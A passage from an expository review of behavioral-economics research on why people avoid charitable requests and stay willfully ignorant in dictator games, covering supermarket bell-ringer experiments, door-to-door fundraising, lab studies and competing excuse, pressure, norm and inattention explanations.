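Andreoni and colleagues list the uncounted door as one of three flaws in their design. They also had only 16 blocks, so an unusually quiet Monday afternoon could distort the results, and they never counted shoppers when there were no ringers. They returned for four days in the summer of 2013 and counted traffic at all three doors with nobody collecting. About 17 percent of the traffic went through the third door.

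Andreoni and colleagues then estimated the summer traffic at the third door from the other two, without using the actual count, as they had done for the original experiment. If quirks of the timetable had produced the original result, the summer estimates should have shown large shifts too. The largest shift was 101 passings, compared with nearly 800 in each of the conditions with a spoken request. They also compared the 23-minute sessions that made up the blocks. Of the 32 sessions with spoken requests, 15 had less traffic at the main doors than any silent session. They put the probability of this happening by chance below one in 10,000.

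These checks are strong evidence that the request changed people's behavior. They do not show how many people avoided a silent ringer, because the store was about 10 percent busier in the original experiment. Andreoni and colleagues could correct for this only by assuming that silent ringers drove almost nobody away. If some shoppers were already using the third door to avoid the bell, the 32.6 percent drop understates how many people avoid a speaking ringer.

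### A colder car park

Trachtman, Steinkruger and colleagues (2015), in *Fair weather avoidance*, repeated the experiment at a supermarket in Anchorage, Alaska, with changes meant to test whether the result would hold. Young men, rather than women, asked shoppers to buy a $1 pin for a little-known kidney charity. The store had only two doors. Nobody collected during half of the twelve one-hour blocks, which provided the control that the Boston study lacked. Assistants counted 7,276 people entering.

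On the three days with ordinary November weather, 51.2 percent of shoppers used the right-hand door when nobody stood there, and 46.2 percent when a man was asking for money. Adjusted for the date and time, the difference was 4.5 percentage points, or 8.9 percent of the people who would normally have used that door. *Fair Weather Avoidance* (Trachtman, Steinkruger and colleagues, 2014), an earlier version of the paper, gave the rate of avoidance as 4.5 percent, but the 8.9 percent figure is the one comparable to Boston's 32.6 percent.

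Avoidance was probably lower in Anchorage because the store had no third door close to the collector. Assistants did not count people leaving, so they missed anyone who avoided the collector on the way out. The lesser-known charity may have mattered too. Three of the seven researchers had also run the Boston study, so this was not an independent replication. The Anchorage study still shows that the effect does not depend on the Salvation Army, on female collectors or on one building.

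On the fourth day the temperature fell to 0°F (−18°C), and 50.9 percent of shoppers used the right-hand door when the man was there, compared with 51.6 percent when he was not. People seemed unwilling to walk further in that cold to avoid him, as we would expect if they weigh the discomfort of a request against the discomfort of a detour. However, the study included only one very cold day, and the man stood at the door for only one hour of it, so something else about the day could explain the result.

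Andreoni and colleagues tried to put a dollar value on the discomfort of being asked. Walking from door 1 to the third door in Boston added about 70 feet, or 16 seconds, which is worth 8 cents at the local average wage of $18 an hour. Avoiding the encounter must have been worth at least that much to people who took the detour, and for someone just barely willing to pass the ringer, saying no must have cost about 8 cents. The researchers estimate that the fundraising cost the average shopper 12 cents, including donations, and that 40 percent of this was the cost of refusing or avoiding. Many people avoid requests, but many of them would probably stop if avoiding them took much more effort.

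### Front doors and advance warning

DellaVigna, List and Malmendier (2012) studied door-to-door fundraising. Some households received no warning. Others found a flyer on the door the day before, announcing when the fundraiser would come, and a third group received a flyer with a "do not disturb" box to tick. A household that wants to give can use the flyer to make sure someone is home, while one that gives only under pressure can use it to be out.

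Households that received the flyer were 9 to 25 percent less likely to open the door, according to Trachtman and colleagues. Knutsson and colleagues report that the flyer also reduced donations and the box reduced them further. If most donors had been eager to give, a warning of the visit should have increased donations. But people who agreed to a visit gave more on average than people who were simply at home, so some donors were willing.

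Not everyone who ignores the doorbell is avoiding a request for money. Answering the door takes time, and some people are afraid to open it to strangers. To allow for this, DellaVigna and his co-authors ran another study to estimate how much people value their time. They then estimated a model in which social pressure is a cost that people pay only when someone asks them for money and that shrinks as they give more. Späth (2021), in *It's me again… Ask Avoidance and the Dynamics of Charitable Giving*, writes this cost as

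s × (n − g) when g is less than n, and zero otherwise

where g is the gift, n is the amount that people think they ought to give, and s is how much each missing dollar bothers them.

For example, suppose that a man thinks he ought to give $10 to a charity. He gets 80 cents' worth of satisfaction from each dollar he gives and, if asked, feels 30 cents' worth of discomfort for each dollar he falls short. If nobody asks him, he gives nothing, because the satisfaction is worth less to him than the money. If someone asks, each dollar he gives brings 80 cents of satisfaction and removes 30 cents of discomfort, so he gives the full $10. Giving leaves him $2 worse off than if nobody had asked, while refusing would leave him $3 worse off. He would therefore pay up to $2 to be out when the fundraiser calls, even though he likes the charity and gives generously when asked.

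DellaVigna and his colleagues model the pressure as coming from being face to face with someone who asks, whereas in the model that Dana and colleagues sketched, the dictator's discomfort comes from what the recipient expects of her. DellaVigna and his colleagues concluded that charities should warn households and let them opt out, because this would be better for both residents and the charity than unannounced visits.

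### Buttons, pop-ups and repeated requests

If only another person's presence creates pressure, people should have no reason to avoid a machine. Recycling machines in Swedish supermarkets provide some evidence about this. They refund the deposits that shoppers pay on cans and plastic bottles. In 2006, a large grocery chain began installing machines with an extra button that donates the refund to charity. Customers who dislike this choice can take their bottles to another shop.

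Knutsson and colleagues compared refunds at more than 180 stores with each store's refunds in the same month a year earlier. Compared with the month before the new machine arrived, refunds fell by about 5,200 kronor per store in the month it arrived and by about 12,300 kronor six months later. For cans alone, the initial drop corresponds to nearly 7,700 cans per store. Knutsson and colleagues conclude that people were avoiding the opportunity to be generous.

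I is difficult to be confident about this, however, because the stores did not install the machines at random.

Stores usually got a new machine when the old one broke down or was no longer worth repairing, and customers who found a broken machine may have started going elsewhere. Refunds also seem to have been falling before the change, although that decline was not statistically significant. The machine also seems unlikely to create much pressure, since a customer can press the ordinary button without refusing anybody, although the next person in the queue might be watching.

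Späth cites several studies in which people avoided requests online. Damgaard and Gravert (2018) found that people unsubscribed from a charity's mailing list, and Exley and Petrie (2018) found that people abandoned an online vote. Adena and Huck (2020) found that people avoided buying tickets on an opera house's website after it asked for donations online. The voters and ticket buyers gave up something they had come for. But repeated requests can also annoy people, and someone who closes a pop-up because it is in the way may feel no pressure to give. The Boston experiment is better evidence of pressure, because a loud bell is annoying too, yet few people seem to have avoided it until the ringer spoke.

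In a laboratory experiment in Göttingen, Späth removed some of the practical reasons for avoiding requests. Each of 178 participants sat alone in a cubicle with €10 in coins and could give some of it to the Red Cross. One group had one opportunity to give and another had three. A third group could tick a box after the first request to prevent further requests. A fourth could tick it only after giving at least 10 cents. Everyone had to wait 30 seconds at each stage, so ticking the box saved no time.

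In the group that could stop the requests freely, 31 percent did so. More than half of these people had already given something, so many of them were avoiding another request rather than refusing to help. But three requests did not raise significantly more money (€1.44 on average) than one (€1.26), and Späth found no effect of social pressure on donations. The group that could opt out freely gave the most, €1.96, though the differences between the groups were not significant. Späth suggests that some participants gave more out of gratitude for the option.

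With about 45 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. Späth also notes that pressure is probably stronger face to face than in an anonymous cubicle. His result still counts against the idea that any repeated request puts people under pressure to give, and it shows that people may decline further requests even when they would have cost little.

### Pressure or empathy

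Andreoni and colleagues accept that the model of DellaVigna and colleagues could explain their own results if a spoken request creates more pressure than a bell and people foresee this. They prefer the explanation behind their chocolate cake comparison, that a request arouses empathy and people regulate that empathy in advance. On this account, a shopper chooses her door in the car park, while she can still weigh her budget calmly. People who avoid requests in this way are "good people" managing their own generosity.

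The two explanations differ on why people avoid being asked. If the request creates social pressure, it is unpleasant in itself, and giving reduces the discomfort. If it arouses empathy, the request is a temptation. Giving in may be pleasant, but the person would give more than she had planned.

The best evidence for empathy comes from a laboratory study by Andreoni and Rao (2011), which Andreoni and colleagues describe. Some dictators exchanged written messages with their recipients before dividing the money. Others only wrote the message they would have sent as the recipient. Both groups gave much more than dictators who did neither, and the imagined conversation raised giving as much as the real one. Nobody had asked the second group for anything, so pressure from being asked cannot explain their larger gifts. But writing such a message also makes a dictator think about what the recipient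 expects, so the model of Dana and colleagues would predict larger gifts even without empathy.

Other evidence favours the pressure explanation, including the private version of the exit experiment. The recipients in that version were as real as those in the standard game and wanted the money as much. If the dictators had wanted to escape their own sympathy, some of them should have paid a dollar to leave, but almost none did. An advocate of the empathy explanation could reply that the private game aroused little sympathy in the first place.

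The Boston results also fit the empathy explanation less well than Andreoni and colleagues suggest. The ringer was not in need herself, and her words did not describe anyone who was, so it is not obvious whom the shoppers would have felt empathy for. If most avoiders would have refused, as Andreoni and colleagues infer, they were not protecting themselves from an irresistible impulse to give. They may have been avoiding guilt, which empathy can cause, but they would have chosen the same door if they simply disliked refusing people. Trachtman and colleagues, who include Andreoni and Rao from the Boston study, acknowledge that that study argued for empathy without verifying it, and that their own adds no evidence about the mechanism.

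Researchers could separate the effects of empathy and pressure by removing either the person who asks or the person in need. A poster with a moving story about one child, beside an unattended collection box, would arouse empathy without anyone to refuse. A collector asking for money for new office furniture would create pressure but little sympathy. If shoppers changed doors to avoid the poster, that would support the empathy explanation, and if they avoided the collector as much as they avoid the Salvation Army's ringers, that would support the pressure explanation.

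### Whether avoiders are looking for an excuse

A defender of the excuse account could say that shoppers who use another door are like dictator-game players who leave a button unclicked, because they keep their money and can tell themselves that they happened to go in the other way. Andreoni and colleagues reply that a shopper who cares about her image has the same opportunity to look generous or mean whether or not the ringer speaks, so if she needed an excuse, she should also have needed one when the ringer was silent. They argue that the excuse account can explain why so few people avoided the silent ringer only if shoppers could plausibly claim not to have noticed a woman in a bright red apron ringing a bell a few feet from the entrance, and if avoiders did not realise they were going out of their way.

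This reply leaves out a simpler excuse. A shopper who walks past a bell ringer who says nothing can tell herself that nobody asked her, even if she saw and heard the ringer. A spoken request removes that excuse, but she can keep it by using another door. The excuse account is therefore consistent with the difference between silence and speech. An avoider can also be aware of what she is doing, since in the self-signalling model a person can knowingly choose ignorance and still protect her self-image.

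The exit experiment is more of a problem for the excuse account, at least for the version based on self-image. A dictator who keeps $10 has the same reason to think badly of herself in the private game as in the standard game, so if people left to protect their self-image, some should have left the private game too. The results suggest that they cared about their social image, meaning what the recipient would think of them. The two accounts are close on this point, because the fear of looking mean is one thing that can make a request unpleasant.

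Visible avoidance helps distinguish a dislike of being asked from a wish for an excuse not to give. An excuse is useful only if it hides a person's reluctance to give, whereas a person who dislikes being asked can say so openly. Many households in the study by DellaVigna and his co-authors ticked the "do not disturb" box on a card at their front door, where the fundraiser would read it. In Göttingen, nearly a third of the participants who were given the option ticked a box saying that they did not want another request. These people did not hide that they were avoiding requests, so the box is hard to call an excuse, although a household that ticked it could still say that it objected to callers and not to charity.

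## The view that avoiders obey norms that bind only those who know or are asked

People who tick a "do not disturb" box may believe that they owe a fundraiser nothing until he asks, and that they are free to keep him from asking. On the norm account, many people who avoid duties think this way. They accept the duty and would fulfil it, at least in part, if it applied to them, but they would rather it didn't. They resemble a shopkeeper who keeps her sales just below a tax threshold. She does not pretend to have paid the tax, and she may scrupulously pay every tax she does owe.

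Spiekermann and Weiss (2016) make the most detailed case for this view in *Objective and subjective compliance*. They argue that a person can take a norm seriously, know exactly what she wants and not deceive herself, and still prefer not to learn certain facts.

### Two readings of a rule

Spiekermann and Weiss point out that people can read the condition of a rule such as "if X, do Y" in different ways. Someone who complies objectively reads it as "if X is the case". She wants to do what the facts require, so if she doesn't know the facts she risks getting it wrong. Someone who complies subjectively reads it as "if I believe that X". She wants to do what her beliefs require, so the duty to do Y arises for her only when she comes to believe X. Even if she doesn't know whether X is true, she can meet her obligation in full without learning more.

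Their example is an employer who thinks she ought to pay a departing employee a bonus if he performed well. She did not see his work, but she can ask two clients about it. One is the employee's friend and replies only with good news, and the other is his enemy and replies only with bad news. Both are honest, and sometimes neither replies. If the employer asks only the enemy, she will either learn that she owes a smaller bonus or hear nothing. On average she saves money, and she has not broken the norm as she understands it.

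In the model, a dictator's satisfaction is

U = v(y) − f(|y − φ|)

where y is the money she keeps, φ is the amount that she thinks she may fairly keep, v is her satisfaction from money, and f is her discomfort at departing from what is fair, which grows faster as the gap widens. For an objective complier, φ depends on the facts. For a subjective complier it depends on her beliefs, so she can change it by choosing what to learn, and news that raises φ leaves her better off. This is true even of someone who keeps everything and feels bad about it, because she feels less bad if she learns that the recipient deserves little. The model therefore covers people who break norms as well as people who follow them, as long as breaking them bothers them.

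People gain by choosing what to learn only if the norm is also coarse, meaning that it requires the same thing of people with different degrees of doubt. Spiekermann and Weiss think most social norms are coarse. Nobody can see whether a neighbour is 60 or 70 percent sure of something, so people cannot enforce a rule that depends on the difference.

### Gold and silver envelopes

Spiekermann and Weiss tested the model at the University of Cologne with 48 dictators, each of whom might have €20 to divide. They had already asked 26 other students how much a dictator ought to give to a recipient who had done well or badly in a quiz. The most common answers were €10 for a high performer and €5 for a low performer, which they announced to everyone in the experiment. After the quiz, the dictators, all of them high performers, each committed to one gift for a high-performing recipient and another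 for a low-performing one. If a dictator did not learn which kind of recipient she had, she would give the average of the two.

The dictators learned only then that they could look for the recipient's result. Their screens showed two gold and two silver envelopes, one of which contained it. A high performer's result was always in a gold envelope and a low performer's in a silver one. Dictators could open one envelope of each colour, just one envelope, or none.

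Suppose a dictator has committed to the announced amounts, so she gives €7.50 if she remains unsure. Half of the recipients are low performers, and for a low performer, a silver envelope holds the result half of the time. If she opens one, she has a one in four chance of learning that she needs to give only €5.

| Envelopes opened | Chance of giving €5 | Chance of giving €7.50 | Chance of giving €10 | Average gift |
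|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 0 | €7.50 |
| Silver only | 1/4 | 3/4 | 0 | €6.88 |
| Gold only | 0 | 3/4 | 1/4 | €8.13 |
| Both | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | €7.50 |

(The table leaves out one complication, which is that a pair with a low performer had only an even chance of getting the €20.)

A silver envelope saves her money only because the norm is coarse and lets her go on giving €7.50 when she opens the envelope and finds nothing, although she then has some reason to think she owes more. Finding nothing lowers the chance that her recipient is a low performer from one half to one third. If the norm tracked her beliefs exactly, she would then owe a third of €5 plus two thirds of €10, or €8.33, and her average gift would still be €7.50.

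Seventeen dictators had committed themselves to giving both kinds of recipient the same amount, so the envelopes could not affect what they gave. Thirty had promised more to high performers. Spiekermann and Weiss excluded one dictator who reported having mixed up the options. Of the thirty, 43.3 percent opened only a silver envelope and 30 percent opened one of each. About three times as many opened only silver as opened only gold, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.029). Most of the seventeen opened both, and hardly any opened only silver. People seem to want all the information they can get when it can't affect what they give, and to become selective when it can cost them money.

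These results are hard to explain if people care only about outcomes, because a dictator who wanted her recipient to get what he deserved would open both. They also count against the idea that people value ignorance for its own sake, since many dictators sought information that would let them give less. Spiekermann and Weiss suggest that consumers do the same when they avoid documentaries about caged hens but eagerly read about organic-food scams.

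The experiment gives less support to the claim that dictators sincerely held a narrow norm. Spiekermann and Weiss imposed the rule about giving the average and told participants it was appropriate. They acknowledge that they did not test how common coarse norms are. The dictators' gifts were also binding, so opening a silver envelope was the only way left to save money. Of the ten silver-only dictators in the group of thirty who explained their choice, seven mentioned money. One said it allowed a larger payoff without a bad conscience, which someone looking for an excuse might also say.

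### The hidden-information game as a matter of obligation

Spiekermann and Weiss argue that the same kind of norm explains why so many dictators in the original hidden-information game did not look. Suppose the norm is that one may take the larger payment unless one is nearly certain that it hurts the other person. A dictator who doesn't know whether it does is then free to take it. If she clicks, she will learn either that she is still free to take it or that she has to give up a dollar, so looking can only add to her obligations. The dictators who clicked and shared may have been objective compliers, who need to know the facts to do the right thing.

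This explanation does not rely on self-signalling. It can also account for the few dictators in Frankfurt who paid 50 cents to remain ignorant, since a dictator who found a conflict and felt bound to share would lose €4.

Spiekermann and Weiss discuss only knowledge, but their reasoning also applies to requests. Shoppers who think they owe a gift only when asked have a reason to avoid a ringer who asks, but not a silent one. Even shoppers who would have refused may accept the norm and avoid the ringer so as not to break it. However, the pressure account predicts the same behavior, so the supermarket experiments do not help us choose between the two accounts.

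### Whether observers accept ignorance

If people share a norm that exempts anyone who doesn't know, observers should not blame a person who acts in ignorance. *Does willful ignorance deflect punishment?* (Bartling, Engl and Weber, 2014) tested this with modified dictator games in which the dictator could choose not to learn how his decision would affect the recipient. A third participant then saw the decision and both players' payoffs, and could punish the dictator.

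When the outcome was unfair, third parties punished dictators who had chosen not to know less than dictators who had looked and then produced the same outcome. We would expect this if knowing makes the duty stricter. But when the outcome was not unfair, third parties punished the ignorant dictators more than the informed ones. Under the narrow norm, a dictator owes nothing until he knows, so one who stayed ignorant and treated nobody unfairly did nothing wrong. Bartling and his co-authors conclude that people punish the act of remaining ignorant, regardless of the outcome.

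So observers seem to apply a further norm, that people should find out what they easily can. Spiekermann and Weiss call such norms "meta-norms". They leave meta-norms out of their model for simplicity, but recommend promoting them as a remedy for selective looking. If most people already accept this norm, someone who doesn't click breaks it even though she follows the norm about sharing. The norm account can then explain why she feels free to take the larger payment, but not why she feels free not to look, unless she is unaware of the norm about looking or doesn't accept it.

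Observers may also be judging character. Kirfel, Gerstenberg and Zultan review research on how people blame the willfully ignorant and propose that blame depends on several inferences, including inferences about the person and about what she knew. An observer who thinks a decent person would have looked may punish a dictator for her character, without having any rule about looking in mind.

Krupka and Weber (2013) developed a method for measuring norms directly. Participants rate how socially appropriate an action is and earn money if their rating matches the most common one, which gives them a reason to report what they think others believe, even if they disagree. Krupka and Weber found that people rated taking the selfish option in ignorance as less inappropriate than taking it knowingly. This supports the claim that ignorance loosens the norm. But the norm account also requires that people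 see nothing wrong with the ignorant choice, which this finding doesn't show.

One experiment came closer to finding this, but for the duty to punish unfairness. Third parties could punish a dictator for being unfair, but they could also avoid learning what the dictator had done. A substantial share of them did not look and did not punish, and this was not inappropriate under the prevailing norm. People seem to feel less obliged to look for wrongs to punish than to find out what harm they may be about to do.

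### Telling people what others do

A norm that people really follow should influence them more when they learn that others follow it. Hua's *I didn't know either* (2025) tested this in an online experiment in which 1,020 Americans played the hidden-information game. Before choosing, they guessed what share of the dictators in earlier experiments had looked at the hidden information. Some then read a message, based on real results, that 10, 30 or 70 percent of earlier participants had stayed ignorant. Others got no message.

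People who read that 70 percent had stayed ignorant were 8 percentage points more likely not to look than those who read 30 percent, and 12 points more likely than those who read 10 percent. The trend across the conditions was statistically significant (p = 0.007). The effects were modest, but they came from a single message.

Participants' existing beliefs mattered more. Among those who got no message, 63 percent of those who expected ignorance to be common stayed ignorant, compared with 22 percent of those who expected most people to look. Beliefs may not have caused all of this difference, since people often assume that others are like themselves, so those who don't want to look may expect others not to look either. The messages provide better evidence of causation, because Hua assigned them at random. Among the 217 participants who expected ignorance to be common, reading that only 10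 percent had stayed ignorant reduced ignorance by about 20 points compared with the other conditions. The other 803 participants were not significantly more likely to stay ignorant after reading that 70 percent of people had.

If people use the behaviour of others as an excuse, we would expect them to exaggerate how many others remain ignorant. To test this, Hua told half of the participants at the start that they would be making the decision themselves. The rest made their guesses while thinking about somebody else's decision and learned only afterwards that they would have to make it. The two groups' guesses were almost the same (p = 0.75). Hua also predicted that participants would use the 70 percent message as an excuse. If it gave permission to people who had wanted it, those who had underestimated ignorance should have moved towards ignorance more readily than those who had overestimated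 it moved away, but they did not.

Hua concludes that people may simply regard ignorance as permissible. But his design made it hard for people to distort their beliefs, because he asked for a number and paid for accuracy. A separate trial without payment produced similar guesses, though. He suggests that people might distort their beliefs when the situation is more ambiguous or more money is at stake. Asking about norms may also have changed how people behaved. Only 32 percent of those who got no message stayed ignorant, compared with more than 60 percent in similar online samples.

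After the game, Hua asked participants how appropriate it was not to look, in their own opinion and in others'. Those who had read that 70 percent of people stayed ignorant thought others would find not looking more appropriate, but the messages did not significantly change their personal ratings. People who behave as others do without changing their own moral opinion are following a social norm in a fairly weak sense. They may be obeying a rule they accept, or they may just feel that nobody will hold the choice against them.

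### Three mechanisms

Later researchers, among them tho Pesch (2023) in *Understanding moral wiggle room*, have restated Dana, Weber and Kuang's explanation of moral wiggle room more exactly. In the restated theory, moral wiggle room is whatever in a situation hides a person's selfish intention from others, and it could make people more selfish in three ways. They may expect less damage to their social image, think that the social norm against selfishness is weaker, or expect to feel less guilt. Social image is the most important of these in the theory, but the three can affect one another. A weaker norm means that others will think less badly of a selfish choice, and expecting less disapproval may reduce guilt.

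The ratings in Krupka and Weber's and Hua's experiments measure perceived norms. The punishments in the experiment by Bartling and his co-authors are evidence about social image, because they show that people who expect others to be more lenient with ignorance are right, at least when the outcome is unfair. The private version of the exit experiment also points to social image. There is less evidence about guilt, and it is mostly what people say about themselves, such as the Frankfurt dictators' statements that they wanted to avoid a bad conscience. The discomfort in Spiekermann and Weiss's model is closer to guilt than to a fear of disapproval, since it arises even if nobody is watching.

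Concern for social image does not easily explain behaviour in the hidden-information game, because dictators decide in private whether to look. Grossman and van der Weele therefore favour self-image, but tho Pesch describes a 2015 experiment by Grossman which found that social image affected giving and self-image did not. In 2024, tho Pesch and Dana raised the possibility that people feel observed when nobody is watching and apply the norms an audience would apply.

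The restated theory does not settle the dispute between the excuse and norm accounts. By its own standard, it would be refuted if researchers found that moral wiggle room made people more selfish but found no evidence for any of the three mechanisms. Evidence for just one mechanism would save it, so it could be correct whether avoiders are protecting their reputations or following a lenient rule.

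### A constraint or an excuse

There is some evidence that norms stop people from looking for information. In *Norms as obligations*, participants played a dictator game in which they could find out payoffs they did not know. Those who had an authoritative norm to follow did so without looking for information that participants without a norm considered important. This happened whatever the norm required, so people were not choosing rules that suited them. The result fits the view of some legal philosophers that a rule gives people a reason to stop weighing other considerations. A person can therefore remain ignorant simply because she thinks a rule has already settled what she should do.

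But the experimenters chose that norm. In ordinary life, people often have several norms to choose from, and *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* describes how someone can reduce her obligations by persuading herself that a more lenient one applies. The dictator who doesn't click may sincerely believe that she owes nothing until she knows, but believe it because it saves her a dollar. The norm account would then correctly describe her belief, and the excuse account would explain why she holds it.

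Hua's comparison could help to separate these possibilities if researchers changed the question. Hua asked what other people do, but self-interest could distort people's views of what an ignorant person ought to do without distorting that belief. Researchers could ask participants whether someone who doesn't know the recipient's payoffs may take the larger payment, and whether she ought to look before deciding. They would tell half the participants beforehand that they were about to make this choice themselves. If the two groups gave the same answers, people would probably hold the narrow norm whether or not it benefits them. If those who knew they were about to choose were more lenient, self-interest would be shaping the norm.

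Researchers could also test whether people still accept the norm when it costs them money. In Hua's experiment, every participant was a recipient as well as a dictator, although they learned this only at the end and could not respond. A new experiment could let a dictator who chose not to look pay to punish another dictator who also chose not to look and whose choice lost her money. If she believes that people owe nothing until they know, she has no complaint against him and should not pay. If she punishes him, she probably does not believe in the norm, or believes in it only when it is useful to her. A few people might punish anyone who cost them money because they were angry about the loss, so the experiment would need a comparison group whose members lost the same amount because of a computer's random choice.

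## How much ignorance is deliberate and how much is inattention

The excuse, pressure and norm accounts disagree about why people choose not to know, but all three assume that people do choose, which may be wrong. A dictator in the hidden-information game might skim the instructions, want to finish, and take the larger payment without ever thinking about the button. She ends up ignorant and a dollar richer, the same outcome as if she had been avoiding a duty. If most dictators who do not look are like her, researchers have mistaken a habit of taking the easiest path for deliberate avoidance.

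### What happens when ignorance takes effort

Grossman (2014), in *Strategic Ignorance and the Robustness of Social Preferences*, varied what dictators had to do to stay ignorant of the recipient's payments. When they had to click to see the payments, 45 percent stayed ignorant. When they had to click either to see the payments or to skip them, 25 percent stayed ignorant. When the payments were shown unless they clicked to hide them, only 3 percent stayed ignorant.

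A sceptic can explain all three of Grossman's figures without assuming that anyone wanted an excuse. Suppose 42 percent of dictators accept whatever happens if they do nothing, 3 percent prefer not to know, and 55 percent want to know. If doing nothing leaves people ignorant, 42 + 3 = 45 percent stay ignorant. If doing nothing informs them, only the 3 percent end up ignorant. If everyone has to click something and the 42 percent click at random, half of them choose ignorance, so the total is 21 + 3 = 24 percent, one point below the 25 percent Grossman found.

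The fit is less impressive than it looks, because two of the three shares come directly from two of the three results. The excuse account also fits the results, since it too implies that fewer people will stay ignorant when they have to choose ignorance actively. Grossman concluded that the use of moral wiggle room is "not merely an artifact" of the default.

Two other results suggest that some of the ignorance is deliberate. In the Santa Barbara experiment, far fewer dictators left the button unpressed after they had committed to their choices than before, although stating those choices in advance had also made them think about the recipient. Grossman and Hua point out that ignorance stayed high in Larson and Capra's replication, where dictators had to choose it actively, but that experiment had only 54 participants, including the recipients.

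### Taking away the motive

Changing the default changes both how much effort it takes to stay ignorant and how good an excuse ignorance provides, so it cannot separate the two explanations. Exley and Kessler (2023), in *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns*, kept the screen the same but removed the motive for staying ignorant. Some participants played the ordinary game. Others made the same choice for two strangers, so the money that would have gone to the dictator went to one of the strangers.

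A dictator who decides for two strangers may still want to seem kind or fair, but doing so costs her no money. She can look at the payoffs and pick whichever option she thinks best. She has no selfish choice to hide, so if she doesn't look, she must have some other reason.

Exley and Kessler ran six studies with 6,421 participants, who had to answer questions about the instructions correctly before they could play. Five studies recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and most of these used stakes of 10 to 60 cents. The fourth study brought 222 undergraduates to a laboratory at the University of Pennsylvania. That study and the sixth, which was online, paid in dollars rather than cents.

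| Study | Did not look, own money at stake | Did not look, deciding for two strangers | Share of ignorance due to image | Share by the older method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 55% | 19% | 51% |
| 2 | 72% | 55% | 24% | 56% |
| 3 | 65% | 52% | 22% | 51% |
| 4 (students) | 62% | 41% | 34% | not available |
| 5 | 65% | 56% | 14% | 40% |
| 6 (higher stakes) | 72% | 51% | 29% | 55% |

(Because of rounding, the shares can differ by a point or two from what the first two columns imply.)

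In every study, more people looked at the information when they had no money of their own at stake, though in the fifth the difference was only marginally significant. So some people do avoid information to keep money with a better conscience. But most of those who did not look in the ordinary game would apparently not have looked even with no money of their own at stake.

The last column uses researchers' earlier method, which subtracts the share of people who act selfishly when they know the payoffs from the share who do not look. Exley and Kessler point out two errors in this method. It counts generous people who overlook the button as excuse-seekers, which makes the estimate too high. It also leaves out selfish people who would take the larger payment anyway but prefer to do so without looking, which makes the estimate too low. The first error seems to be much larger.

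People might pay less attention when none of their own money is at stake. More of them would then overlook the button, and the comparison would understate the part that image plays. Exley and Kessler checked this in the fifth study with a version in which the dictator received both payments herself. Option A paid her 60 cents plus either 10 or 50 cents, and option B paid her 50 cents plus whichever of the two amounts A did not include. If she took A without looking, she could expect 90 cents. If she looked, she could take B for $1.00 when A paid only 70 cents, and A when it paid $1.10, for an expected $1.05. Yet 55 percent did not look, almost the same as the 56 percent who did not look when they decided for strangers.

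These people gave up an average of at least 15 cents, in a task that paid about a dollar, because they didn't make one click. Since they had no duty to avoid and nobody to impress, this result is the most direct evidence for the inattention account, although people who do many small tasks for pay may hurry more than most.

Exley and Kessler then looked for other reasons people stay uninformed. Someone deciding for two strangers might not want to learn that she has to favour one of them, or might hope for the outcome she prefers and not want bad news. In two of the studies, they removed both motives by setting the first payment at 50 cents whichever option she chose. Ignorance fell from 54 to 44 percent.

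Some participants had to say whether they wanted to see the payoffs before they could choose an option. With the new payments, ignorance fell from 45 to 20 percent among those who decided for strangers, and from 47 to 25 percent among those who received a payment themselves. With the ordinary payments, it fell from 65 to 21 percent. A separate question is easier to understand and harder to overlook, and participants can't skip it to finish sooner.

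Confusion and laziness cannot fully explain why participants stayed ignorant. When one option was better for both players and participants saw the payoffs without having to ask, 97 percent chose it. They evidently read what was on the screen and cared enough to act on it.

A person who misses the button by accident is not trying to avoid a duty, but she may still use her ignorance as an excuse. Exley and Kessler suggest that some participants may have been "happily surprised" to find that they could take the larger payment without knowing that it hurt anyone. This may be why selfish choices rose by 20 to 28 points in four of the five studies that measured them, even though most of the ignorance had nothing to do with image. In the fifth study, they rose by only 7 points.

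### What the choices of those who look can tell us

*Ignorance by Choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023), the largest body of evidence on the other side, is a meta-analysis of 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants in variants of the hidden-information game. Forty percent of participants did not look at the hidden information, and generous choices were 15.6 percentage points less common than among people who had been given it.

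To find out whether this ignorance was deliberate, Vu and her colleagues compared people who had clicked to get the information with people whom the experimenters had simply told. Those who had clicked were 7 percentage points more likely to choose generously. In an article for SPSP, a society of social psychologists, Vu explains that if all ignorance came from distraction or confusion, generous and selfish people would be equally likely to look, and the two groups would behave alike. Since they did not, she concludes that some people stayed ignorant at least partly because they wanted an excuse.

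The comparison does show that looking is related to caring. But the two could be related even if nobody wanted an excuse, because generous people have a reason to look and people who will take the $6 whatever they find do not.

The published figures show how much this simpler explanation can account for. Of every 100 people, 55 choose generously when told the consequences. When looking is optional, 60 look, and 37 of those (62 percent) choose generously. The other 18 of the 55 must be among the 40 who do not look. The remaining 22 who do not look would have taken the larger payment anyway.

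Now suppose that nobody wants an excuse, and that 32 of every 100 people overlook the button, generous and selfish alike. All of the generous people who notice it click, but a quarter of the selfish people who notice it don't bother. This means 37 of the 55 generous people and 23 of the 45 selfish people click, and the other 40 stay ignorant. Of those who click, 62 percent choose generously. The overall share of generous choices falls to 37 percent, or slightly more if a few ignorant people give up a dollar blindly, compared with the 39 percent that Vu reports.

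So the 7 points would appear without any excuse-seeking if attentive, caring people are the ones who choose to look. The arithmetic is rough because it treats averages over many different experiments as if they described one population. It also assumes that looking does not itself make people more generous, but someone who has just asked how her choice affects another person may find it awkward to ignore the answer.

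The most important question is why the 18 would-be sharers did not look, since it is their ignorance that changes the outcome for recipients. They may have avoided the information to have an excuse for not sharing, or simply missed it through inattention, and the meta-analysis is consistent with both explanations. Vu and her colleagues therefore worded their conclusion cautiously, writing that people engage in ignorance "(at least partially)" to have an excuse for selfishness, according to the British Psychological Society (BPS).

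Other findings rule out the most extreme form of the inattention account, in which no one reads the screen. Grossman and Hua report that the chance of doing harm and the price of looking both affect how many people look, which could not happen if participants had not read about them. But a caring person also has less reason to look when a conflict is unlikely or the information costs more, so these results are evidence that people were paying attention, not that they wanted an excuse. Grossman and Hua also cite Momsen and Ohndorf (2023), who argue that inattention alone cannot explain willful ignorance.

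### Why the rate varies so much

The share of people who do not look is typically 40 or 45 percent, but it varies widely. In the 14 studies that Grossman and Hua compare, it ranges from 16 to 73 percent and is more than a third in 11 of them. Some of this variation comes from differences in incentives, which any of the accounts would predict, but much of it comes from details that should hardly matter to someone determined not to know.

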